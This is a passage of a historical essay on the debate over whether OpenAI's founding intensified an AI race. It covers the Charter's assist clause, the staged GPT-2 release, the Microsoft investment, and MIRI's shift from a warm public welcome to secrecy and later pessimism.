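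That is probably the right question, but anyone who starts a lab will answer it in their own favour. Someone who distrusted OpenAI could use the same reasoning to found a third lab, and someone who distrusted that lab could found a fourth. Good intentions also make a race less intense only if rivals can recognise them, and in Hoffman's story the two careful teams could not recognise each other's.

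On LessWrong, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* drew a defence closer to the founders' own. One commenter wrote that OpenAI existed to stop any single company or government from having AI to itself, and that solving the alignment problem was not really its purpose. But the commenter thought OpenAI was poorly located for this, because it was subject to American law and based in the small part of California where much of the field already worked. The commenter thought one government would find it harder to control a lab in Canada, Sweden or Japan, or one with independent branches in several countries. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman still use the general argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, they wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

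Christiano, however, thought a monopoly on AI had always been "extremely remote". He said so while arguing that OpenAI's publications did little harm, but the claim also weakens the case for founding OpenAI. If he was right, its founders had started a rival to Google to prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened.

### Whether the race was on already

Several readers thought Hoffman misunderstood the field. One pointed out that Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Google Brain all had large research groups older than OpenAI, and that Facebook's group described its aim as understanding and building systems with human-level intelligence. The reader wrote that it made almost no sense to call this a race between DeepMind and OpenAI. Hoffman accepted that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance and that Demis Hassabis might just be good at promoting it, though he noted that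 Open Philanthropy seemed to have the same impression. This was a serious problem for the argument that OpenAI had made a race more likely, because OpenAI could not have taken away DeepMind's lead if DeepMind had no real lead.

Andrew Schreiber, another reader of Hoffman's blog, expected a race but thought OpenAI had little to do with it. He blamed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals. Go matters far more in China, Japan and Korea than chess does in the West, and Schreiber expected that governments there would not let DeepMind humiliate them again. He pointed to new supercomputers in China and Japan, and to the Asian teams that had taken the top places in a leading image-recognition contest. He thought China would see any attempt to slow AI development worldwide as bad faith. He believed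 the remaining hope was to make progress on safety as fast as possible and share the results freely, and he called OpenAI "a massive boon" for that purpose.

A commenter who agreed about AlphaGo added that it had directly prompted a Korean investment in AI. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not start the race, but it shifts the blame to DeepMind, the other AGI lab, which people worried about AI had also helped to fund. If one spectacular result from DeepMind could make governments race, a second lab seeking such results was likely to make things worse.

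LessWrong readers had a similar exchange about secret government projects. One argued that the race to fear was between the United States and China, and that getting rid of OpenAI or merging it with DeepMind would not stop that race. Another replied that doing so might help, because negotiating a settlement, or at least keeping a cautious standoff, would be easier if fewer groups could plausibly build a dangerous AI.

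### Openness as a way to build trust

Hoffman had cited Scott Alexander's and Nick Bostrom's arguments against open publication. The fullest answer on LessWrong came from a commenter who was "torn on the question" and listed the advantages of openness. The commenter argued that outsiders can find mistakes in an open design. A secret project, in the commenter's view, frightens others into starting their own secret projects or into sabotage and theft, whereas others gain little by attacking a team that gives its work away. The commenter added that working in the open helps a developer show that it is not trying to impose its own values on everyone else.

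The same commenter raised a problem for people like Bostrom, who wanted labs to share safety techniques but eventually hold back their most powerful methods. A technique for controlling an AI might work only on the kind of system its inventors built, so a rival might need the system too. Someone replied that giving a technology away makes it the minimum every competitor needs, and that any country with a university computer science department would become a possible combatant.

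Christiano thought both sides exaggerated. He argued that nobody in the future would reach the forefront of AI because they had read papers from 2017, since computing hardware and good researchers would matter much more. He agreed that an unconditional commitment to publish everything could become a problem, and he wished OpenAI had explained itself differently.

One reader assured Hoffman that everyone close to OpenAI knew it was open "in name only" and valued openness only as long as it was safe. A January 2016 email from Ilya Sutskever, still private at the time, shows this was roughly right. Hoffman answered that "winks by insiders" count for little compared with public promises. He wrote that when a lab promises to do something experts consider harmful and few of them complain, something is going badly wrong, whatever the lab secretly plans. His point is fair, because a rival deciding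 how fast to move could only go by what OpenAI said in public.

### Steering from inside, or distracting everyone else

A LessWrong reader who knew people at OpenAI thought that Gym and Universe, two free software toolkits the lab had released, had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up AI a little. But the reader also wondered whether Christiano and people like him simply lacked influence so far, and whether hiring more of them would be enough to change the lab. Someone replied that this had no chance of working unless everyone openly agreed that OpenAI's original mandate had not promoted long-term safety.

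On the blog, Jeffrey Ladish made a stronger case for working from the inside. He argued that AI researchers listen to people who advance their field, and that whoever builds AGI will need to have taken safety research seriously. He did not think MIRI or FHI could change the field's culture this way, because they produced nothing that AI researchers respected as much as real advances. Hoffman doubted that respect for the words "AI safety" would do much good unless some of those researchers went on to do safety research. He also thought OpenAI was diluting the term by treating wide access to AI as a safety measure. Christiano conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time.

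Sarah Constantin extended the argument that OpenAI was a distraction. MIRI wanted to prove that even a rapidly improving superintelligence would be safe, which she expected to require new fields of mathematics or computer science. Christiano worked on "prosaic AI", meaning advanced systems built with roughly existing methods. She saw nothing wrong with trying the easier problem first, but feared that OpenAI's fame would convince technical people that the easier problem was the whole problem. They also had a selfish reason to believe this, because if AI safety was much like ordinary machine learning, they could work on it without hurting their careers.

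Christiano replied that MIRI thought his approach could not work, not that his problem was too easy. He gave the approach about even odds of working, and wanted people to try the easy approaches extensively before rallying behind a very hard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who later joined the discussion, thought Christiano's approach was both far easier than MIRI's and probably impossible.

Hoffman's race charge has held up better since then than his distraction charge. Today's most capable systems grew out of deep learning, the case he thought less likely, so people who studied how to align such systems were studying the relevant kind. It also matters much more, as a result, whether OpenAI sped up a race.

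### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a page of principles to guide it until AGI arrived. OpenAI wrote that it was worried the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

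OpenAI's promise to help the leader instead of competing with it was its most direct answer to the charge of racing. In the race model, the leader skimps on safety because the runner-up might overtake it. If the runner-up will help instead, the leader can take its time. The promise also rewards care, because only a safety-conscious leader gets the help. All of this depends on the leader believing that OpenAI would keep the promise.

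OpenAI would decide for itself, with no outside judge, whether a rival had the right values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI. Each of those decisions could mean giving up what it had worked for. The decision about values would probably be the hardest. In 2018 the project most likely to reach AGI first was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders did not trust Google or Hassabis with AGI, so they could have sincerely concluded that they should not help DeepMind.

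OpenAI would also have to estimate a rival's chances from whatever the rival chose to reveal, and labs were likely to reveal less as they got closer to AGI. It is also unclear what would count as success. If it means being first to AGI, only one project at a time can have a better-than-even chance, and in a close race between three equal labs none of them does, so the suggested trigger would not be met in the kind of race the clause was written to prevent. If success means building AGI at all, two careful rivals could qualify at once, and the Charter has no rule for choosing between them.

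Under the promise, OpenAI could compete until someone came that close, and another part of the Charter committed it to doing so. OpenAI wrote that it had to be on "the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is the supporters' case for engagement applied to a whole lab, and it has the same weakness that critics saw in the founding of OpenAI, which is that every lab that competes at the front in order to make AGI safe adds to the competition.

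The promise still stands in 2026, but it is not a legal duty. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware had OpenAI's new for-profit company adopt the Charter in 2025, but the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be binding. The advocacy group has since asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the promise and to explain how it would carry it out (Not For Private Gain (2026)).

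### Holding back GPT-2

The Charter also contained a public version of what Sutskever had written privately in 2016. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It acted on this ten months later, in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version. GPT-2 is a language model, trained on about eight million web pages, that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Over the rest of the year, OpenAI released larger versions, which had more parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training).

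| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million and later corrected them.)

OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The delay gave OpenAI time to share the larger versions with a few outside research groups and watch for misuse. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

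Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. Reporters had seen the model before most researchers heard of it, and news outlets ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a researcher at Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Critics also pointed out that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of something OpenAI had already built. None of this proves that OpenAI wanted publicity more than safety. If labs would ever need to withhold their work, it made sense to practise on a system that was not very dangerous, and OpenAI said at the time that the field would eventually have to develop such practices. But a lab that competes for staff and money benefits from such headlines whatever its motives.

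The delay did very little to slow rivals. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, and in August two young computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing to train. A careless developer like Alexander's Dr. Amoral could have waited for that copy or trained his own. Also in August, Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large. OpenAI had told everyone on the first day the most useful thing a competitor could learn from GPT-2, which was that making a language model much bigger made it much better.

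In Altman (2026), *Our principles*, Altman called the original fear "a misplaced worry", but said it had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems so that society can adjust to each. This may well help society adjust, but it also requires regular releases, and each one shows competitors what is now possible.

### The case that developers can cooperate

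Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's July 2019 paper was OpenAI's most careful answer to the idea that competition must lead to carelessness. In their model, a company decides whether to be careful by weighing its trust in its rival, *p*, against four possible payoffs, *a* to *d*.

They identified five changes that make cooperation more likely, and each affects one part of that calculation:

| Change | Effect in the model |
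|---|---|
| More trust that the rival will be careful | *p* rises |
| A larger gain when both are careful | *a* rises |
| A smaller loss for a company that is careful alone | *b* rises |
| A smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival | *c* falls |
| A worse result when neither is careful | *d* falls |

Trust between companies may not be enough to make them careful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company gets 4 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 5 if only it is careless and 1 if both are careless. It does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so it will be careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. If a regulator or a court takes 2 away from any company that is careless while its rival is careful, the 5 becomes a 3. The company then does better by being careful whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than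 not to be careful. Meetings, joint research and friendships between labs begin to make a difference only once there is such a penalty.

They recommended four things companies could start on immediately: correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about each other, doing joint research, opening their work to more outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards. OpenAI's work with DeepMind on learning from human ratings was a good example of joint research. A commenter on Hoffman's blog had cited that project in June 2017 in reply to his claim that the two labs would race.

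The paper is a good reply to anyone who thought a race to the bottom was inevitable. It does less to answer Hoffman's claim that OpenAI made a race more likely, because the other labs could have taken the same steps without OpenAI, and there would have been one fewer lab to persuade. In 2019, AGI also had no real equivalent of the regulation and liability that help keep drug companies careful, so the labs had to rely mostly on trust, and OpenAI soon gave its rivals a new reason to doubt its patience.

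### Microsoft's billion dollars

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment and pay out profits, under the control of the original nonprofit. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for those in the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. On 22 July Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for turning research into products. OpenAI argued that donations could not cover the computing needed to build AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology under this structure did not extend to AGI, which left open the possibility of never selling it.

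Critics thought Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in 2019 put new pressure on OpenAI. Donors to a nonprofit can wait indefinitely for results, but OpenAI would now have to show progress to raise more money from investors. In February 2020 Karen Hao, who had interviewed nearly three dozen people for MIT Technology Review, reported that competition and the growing need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of openness and collaboration. The deal also gave Microsoft a stake in the race. OpenAI's founders had been worried about Google when they started the organization in 2015, and they were now helping one of Google's largest competitors catch up.

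Microsoft partnered with OpenAI partly because it was worried about Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the company's leaders that Google's lead in training large models had made him "very, very worried." The email became public in 2024 through an antitrust case against Google. Microsoft would surely have increased its spending on AI even without OpenAI, but Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind Google, so the partnership probably gave Google a serious rival sooner.

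The cap on investors' returns was supposed to limit the pressure. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed it beside the Charter's promise as something that removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing a catastrophically dangerous system. But the cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could make $1 billion before it had any effect. Until OpenAI succeeded on that enormous scale, investors had the usual reasons to want products soon and to want OpenAI ahead of its rivals.

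### The argument after GPT-3

In mid-2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples, and it convinced more people that scaling up deep learning might be enough to reach AGI. In August someone on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, asked whether OpenAI's work was increasing the risk of human extinction. He wrote that friends had been asking him this and that he could find little discussion of it since Hoffman's post. He later reworded the question to assume that OpenAI meant well, so that people would argue about the consequences of its work rather than its motives.

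A former MIRI employee replied that "increasing" means nothing without a baseline, using MIRI as an example. To judge whether MIRI reduces risk, one could compare the real world with one in which all its staff vanish, it closes and they find other jobs, it becomes part of another organisation, or it keeps its staff but loses its mission. A donor would instead want to know what happens if MIRI has slightly more or less money. These comparisons can give different answers. For instance, firing anyone at MIRI might make things worse even if hiring anyone else would not help. Dustin Moskovitz and his critics later had the same problem with baselines when discussing the $30 million grant.

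The questioner compared the real world with one in which OpenAI did not exist but its researchers did. He found that this left the question largely open. The world would have been better off without OpenAI if the danger came from the lab's push to build ever-larger models and its safety researchers could have found funding elsewhere. It would have been worse off if someone less careful would have built the same models anyway and OpenAI gave its safety team unusual support.

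The former MIRI employee thought OpenAI's main effect was on the people it hired, and that it could affect them in three ways. The first was resources. Money and computing power help researchers do more good if their work points in a good direction and more harm if it doesn't, though researchers of the second kind might get similar resources from another employer. The second was direction-shifting. Many engineers just want to make machine learning work better and don't much mind what it is for, so a manager can move them from missile guidance to cancer detection, or persuade them to delay a release. The third he called osmosis. Many researchers think mainly about technical problems and pick up their opinions on larger questions from the people they eat lunch with.

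All three can work in either direction. The questioner thought osmosis was the clearest point in OpenAI's favour, but he wanted to know whether safety was part of the culture for all the lab's engineers or only for its safety team. He also noted that GPT-3 was exciting enough to draw students into capabilities research without much thought for safety. That effect extends to people OpenAI never hires, so it can't be measured by looking only at OpenAI's staff.

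The former MIRI employee still supported OpenAI, with reservations. He believed that a larger share of its technical staff worked on reducing risks than at DeepMind, though a smaller share than at MIRI, and he did not know whether it was large enough. He was glad that the "Open" in its name no longer meant much. He advised people who took safety seriously to consider working there, especially on the teams that dealt with it most directly.

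He also explained why so few well-informed people argued about this in public. Those who knew OpenAI best were close to it and had to be careful what they said. Anyone who wanted to change the lab had to persuade its leaders, who might stop listening after a frank public attack. Praise was also much easier to give than blame. Someone could happily name three OpenAI researchers who were making the world safer, but naming three who were making it more dangerous would hurt the critic and might endanger the people named.

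Worries about researchers' physical safety had already come up in the 2017 discussion on LessWrong, where one reader described a friend in a leading machine-learning group who was less afraid of superintelligence than of being murdered by people who feared it. An anonymous programmer claimed to have received death threats from members of the forum, but declined to give evidence when another reader demanded it. In a further reply, a commenter begged anyone thinking of violence not to commit it, and warned that a race between frightened researchers would be much worse than the one they already feared. The reported threats, real or not, gave careful people another reason to keep criticism of individuals private.

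As a result, the people who could have settled the factual questions about OpenAI, such as how much it spent on safety and how it reacted to news from DeepMind, mostly took no part in the public argument. An outsider reading the thread in 2020 would have learned very little about the lab, though a good deal about how to think about the problem.

One of the sharpest critics in the thread wrote that projects trying to build AGI should meet exceedingly high standards. He believed OpenAI was trying to build it as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, and was probably bringing AGI closer. He also expected to disagree with its leaders about alignment. But he gave OpenAI a lot of credit for how it released its models and for capping its investors' profits, because both seemed to go against its short-term interests for the sake of everyone else. He was also grateful for its support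 of its safety researchers, and said his view could easily change.

His reasons for trusting OpenAI were about its leaders' character, so they did not resolve his fears about its speed. The evidence about character could also become outdated, because OpenAI could reverse its decisions, as it did when it removed the cap on profits in its 2025 restructuring.

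## MIRI's public welcome, private doubts and turn to secrecy

MIRI's staff wrote warmly about OpenAI when it launched, though many people remember the institute as having warned against the lab from the start. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), published on launch day, executive director Nate Soares called the new lab the biggest news of an eventful month. He had been talking to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman while they put their team together, and he looked forward to working with them. He wrote that he was excited to see OpenAI join the field and optimistic that it would do promising alignment research as well as capabilities research. He quoted the founders' aim of distributing AI as broadly as was safely possible, but did not discuss whether that was wise or whether a second AGI lab might start a race.

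Soares later crossed out the sentence about his excitement and optimism, explaining in a note dated November 2021 that it was misleading in two ways. As far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015, but had expressed only the optimism. He had also meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities lab that might do a good amount of alignment research too, but a reader could think he was hoping for plenty of both.

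Soares wrote the correction from memory, when MIRI had become far gloomier about AI in general, so it can't establish how strong his doubts were in 2015. But he gained little by admitting that he had misled his readers, which is a reason to believe he had some doubts. He did not cross out the sentence about collaboration.

His welcome seems to have reassured people, though readers who followed AI risk were less pleased than he was when they discussed the launch online. One hoped the founders had thought their plan through. Another compared it to giving everybody a nuclear reactor and instructions for making a bomb. A third, who did not yet trust OpenAI on safety, was reassured to hear that MIRI was "actively in touch with those guys". These are only a few comments, but they suggest that MIRI's approval gave the lab some legitimacy among its most likely critics.

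The early public warnings came from readers like these and from Scott Alexander. Six days after OpenAI launched, he argued against its openness on Slate Star Codex, drawing on Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's fear of a hard takeoff. People may remember the warning as MIRI's because Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had done much to spread the ideas behind it.

MIRI also had practical reasons to be polite. It was raising money that month, and one reader had been sure that Altman, who had been talking about AI risk for months, was arranging to fund MIRI. The institute was small and hoped to influence OpenAI, which had $1 billion in pledges, so it had little to gain by attacking the lab on its first day.

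### Mild doubts in public, 2016

By the following autumn MIRI was willing to state some doubts openly. On 12 October it took questions from effective altruists, one of whom asked what it thought of OpenAI (MIRI 2016). Rob Bensinger, answering for MIRI, said that OpenAI, like DeepMind, was primarily a capabilities organisation with an unusual interest in long-term safety. He said MIRI regarded the people at OpenAI as collaborators and was on good terms with many of them. MIRI had helped lead a discussion of safety at a recent OpenAI event and had contributed to the lab's Gym toolkit. Bensinger was also very happy with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford.

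Bensinger explained how OpenAI had changed MIRI's plans. More leading labs meant more opportunities for conflicts and arms races, which he called a serious risk, so MIRI now spent more of its outreach time encouraging the big labs to collaborate. More money for cutting-edge research also meant that AGI would arrive sooner, so MIRI gave somewhat more attention to work that would be useful in that case. But OpenAI was a nonprofit that said it wanted labs to work together, and it might become a useful mediator between them. It was also better placed than MIRI to persuade sceptics that AI risk was serious, which left MIRI freer to do research.

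Bensinger's answer mentioned a more intense race and faster progress, the two main harms that Benjamin Hoffman would describe six months later in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. But Bensinger presented them as changes MIRI had to adapt to, and did not say that OpenAI should change course or that anyone should refuse to support it. A reader could have learned from his answer that OpenAI carried serious risks and still concluded that MIRI was, on the whole, glad it existed.

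MIRI was not planning to build AGI itself, so its research could protect people only if someone at a lab chose to use it. In the same session Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, said that MIRI had pretty good relationships with many of the leading AI teams and that most of them were fairly safety-conscious. He expected those teams to eagerly adopt any alignment breakthrough from MIRI that an expert could easily see was useful. Publicly condemning a lab might have made its staff unwilling to use MIRI's work.

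The labs also gave MIRI some credibility. In a fundraising post that October, MIRI listed Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind among the leading researchers who had expressed concern about general AI. MIRI had spent years trying to convince people that its subject was respectable, and it could now point to prominent scientists who agreed, some of whom were trying to build AGI.

### What MIRI wanted from an AGI project

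None of this meant that MIRI trusted any lab to build AGI. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) set out the conditions he thought a project should meet. He wrote it in 2017, but MIRI did not publish it until 30 May 2022. Bensinger explained under the post that staff had wanted to release it for years but had repeatedly failed to revise it to their satisfaction, so they published the original with little editing. It is therefore good evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2017, though outsiders could not read it then.

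| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people who control the project, legally and in practice, deserve to be trusted with an AGI |
| Research closure | The project can keep its results within a trusted group and does not release them by default |
| Strong operational security | Spies and thieves cannot take the code or enough information to recreate it |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff credibly aim to benefit everyone, now and in the long run |
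| Alignment mindset | People with real technical authority expect alignment to be very hard and look for ways their system could fail |
| Sufficient resources | The project can stay at the front, with enough of a lead to spend time on safety |

The public did see a shorter version in MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which listed much the same conditions and added that the project must give alignment work very high priority. MIRI wrote that it did not believe any existing project met all of them, though it saw various ways that projects could get there. Its assessment covered OpenAI and DeepMind without naming them. MIRI also wrote that it was "generally on good terms" with leading and up-and-coming developers. Someone deciding in 2017 whether to fund or join a lab could learn that MIRI considered them all inadequate, but not which conditions each lab failed.

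OpenAI probably failed several of the conditions that year. Its founders were quarrelling over who would control it, it published most of its research, and it put little into alignment. Outsiders could not judge whether DeepMind met the conditions because it was too secretive about its ethics board.

MIRI arrived at such strict conditions by reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. It thought humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wanted, because a hurried answer would probably be badly wrong. Someone would first have to end the acute danger from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way was for a project to build a limited AGI, with only the abilities it needed, and use it to develop a technology that would do this. The developers would need to understand at every stage how their system was solving problems, and they would need enough of a lead to take their time.

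So MIRI was open to AGI being built, and mainly hoped that an exceptionally careful project would build it first, with time to spare. Many supporters of engagement hoped for something similar, but disagreed with MIRI about how careful a project had to be and whether the existing labs were close to good enough. OpenAI's founders had also wanted AI to be widely distributed, while MIRI's plan depended on a project that could keep its work secret. By MIRI's standards, another lab near the front that published its results was unhelpful because it both reduced the leader's lead and helped others catch up.

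The conditions are hard to satisfy together. A project that could end the danger from everyone else's AGI would have enormous power, which is what OpenAI's founders feared Google would get. To guard against this, MIRI wanted the people in charge to be trustworthy and committed to the common good. But two of the other conditions required the project to keep its work secret and guard it closely, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether its leaders had those qualities. Rivals would have the same trouble. A project far enough ahead could perhaps ignore their suspicions, but in a close race secrecy might make things worse.

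### Research undisclosed by default

In November 2018 MIRI itself adopted a form of research closure. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares announced that most of MIRI's results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered most of the new lines of work that MIRI (2017) had described to donors the year before, when it said that its view of the strategic landscape had changed.

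Soares described the aim of the research as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he had been confused about infinity in much the same way as the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about terms like "optimization". MIRI wanted new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the outset, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train deep-learning systems.

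He was afraid that clearer ideas about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and he used two comparisons to explain when this would matter. The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. It makes calculations safer but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. The second was probability theory. An engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning. If alignment theory was like probability theory, publishing it might speed up capabilities research in a way nobody had foreseen.

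Soares thought it was very difficult to tell which kind of idea MIRI had, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured caution and "potentially very long delays". By treating safety research as a possible source of danger too, he went further than Bostrom, who had still wanted labs to share their safety techniques, and further than the critics of OpenAI's openness had asked anyone to go.

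The policy also had a psychological purpose. Soares said that he and other researchers had caught themselves flinching from ideas before considering whether those ideas might advance capabilities. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, people reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. The new policy let them have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. The evidence for these benefits was the researchers' own impressions, which may be reliable about how they felt but are less so about whether they had better ideas.

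Soares also thought outsiders were not losing much. He compared MIRI's unfinished work, at best, to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. He thought most practical scientists could wait for the equations. MIRI was in a hurry and would rather spend time on research than on explaining half-formed ideas.

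He said he expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers, and harder to judge them because it would have fewer chances to try working with them. It would get less useful feedback from visitors and scientists elsewhere. Other safety researchers would get fewer of its insights, and donors would have trouble telling whether its work deserved support. He planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but he thought MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full.

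These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and it thought others were doing plenty of outreach. Bensinger had counted OpenAI among them in his 2016 answer, so the lab's existence had made it a little easier for MIRI to withdraw. Soares wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to influence or persuade the wider field at all. He still praised OpenAI's staff, and described Christiano as a top-tier researcher working directly on the core of the alignment problem.

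MIRI had a lot to lose in recruitment. In 2017 it set a goal of hiring ten research staff over the next two years, and in its 2018 fundraiser it reported a gain of two so far. That figure came too early to show any effect of the policy. Funding was less of a problem than Soares had feared. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

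In 2022 comments on Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. He later added that they had seen some results, but too few given how soon they expected AGI. Secrecy may not have caused the poor results, since MIRI had chosen an exceptionally hard problem, but it meant few outsiders could tell MIRI it was on the wrong track or suggest a better one.

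Soares had also admitted in 2018 that secrecy mattered less if AGI was near. If deep learning was already close to producing it, MIRI's theories would have little time to affect capabilities research, and most of their value would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. Today's most capable systems came from deep learning, so MIRI probably gave up outside feedback to guard against a smaller danger than it feared. Soares could not have known this in 2018, when MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

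### Yudkowsky's verdict in 2021

In his best-known attack on OpenAI, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2021 that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He added that this harm outweighed everything else anyone involved had done in their lives. He was writing more than five years after the launch, and his view was very different from what Soares had published for MIRI on the day.

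Yudkowsky has since said that he despaired at the time. In a 2023 podcast quoted by Quotewise, he said that a conference about the risk of an AI disaster had led to OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He said the founders had worried about secret elites getting AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it. He probably meant the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which MIRI helped to organise, according to Timelines Wiki. If he remembers his reaction correctly, MIRI's welcome hid its co-founder's opinion from the donors and recruits who relied on it. But after eight years, he may well remember such an important disappointment as worse than it felt at the time.

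People who read the 2021 statement immediately asked what cooperation Yudkowsky meant. One wanted to know whether OpenAI had made AI research more competitive or had stopped safety researchers from talking to each other. It doesn't seem to have stopped them from talking, since safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were working together by 2017. A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky argued that OpenAI had made research more competitive, because two leading AGI labs are much harder to coordinate than one. The reader added that OpenAI had encouraged a belief that all AI research should be public, which would put pressure on a lab that wanted to go slowly, and that its work on ever-larger language models had shown other companies what was possible and drawn them in. The reader conceded that most of this would presumably have happened eventually without OpenAI.

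The main objection is that the cooperation was unlikely to last. One sceptic doubted that labs would have cooperated much over the following six years even if nobody had founded OpenAI. Another pointed out that countries only partly manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and expected cooperation on AI to be harder still because AI was cheap to develop, changed quickly and offered a large strategic advantage.

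The record from 2015 mostly supports the sceptics. Google already had several large competitors in AI, and no agreement bound any of them to slow down. Any cooperation was probably an understanding among a few people who knew each other, such as Demis Hassabis's reported plan to use DeepMind's lead for safety work. OpenAI could have damaged such an understanding. But Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn both described the loss only years afterwards, and neither has shown that the understanding would have survived the first serious rival, whoever founded it.

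Others thought openness could help labs cooperate. One reader argued that arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia relied on each side being able to inspect the other's weapons, and that a lab has less reason to rush if it knows its rivals will publish. Labs would also need some history of sharing before they trusted each other with anything as important as AGI. The reply was that the leading labs could share information with each other when the time came, and that publishing everything before then would only increase the number of labs they had to trust.

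One critic noted that if founding OpenAI did as much harm as Yudkowsky claimed, then popularising the fear of AGI that moved its founders to act might have done comparable harm. By that reasoning, Yudkowsky himself bears some responsibility for OpenAI, and also for DeepMind, because he helped Hassabis meet his first large investor.

He also gave a reason to think that cooperation would not have saved anyone. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from November 2021, he attributed his pessimism to technical problems rather than social ones. He said that even if the social situation were vastly better, a few well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". On that view, OpenAI could have ruined humanity's chances only by using up time in which researchers might have solved the alignment problem. MIRI's own results give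 little reason to think that a few more years would have been enough.

Anna Salamon, who was on MIRI's board in 2018, gave a partial explanation in 2021 of why so little of this had reached the public earlier. She wrote that she used to avoid such discussions, acting as if "a benevolent conspiracy" had worked out which conversations would help AI politics. She now believed in it less and thought people needed to reason about OpenAI in public because they had no private forum that worked across organisations. An OpenAI employee of more than five years agreed, though the subject had often made them anxious. Someone else still preferred private conversations, fearing that public criticism would drive the most sympathetic staff out of the lab and harden the rest.

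MIRI has since given up hoping that a careful project will win. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in a 2025 book that people can still prevent superintelligence, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. In Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, Yudkowsky says that every lab trying to build superintelligence should shut down and that the law should treat OpenAI no differently from the others.

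## Taking a job at a lab

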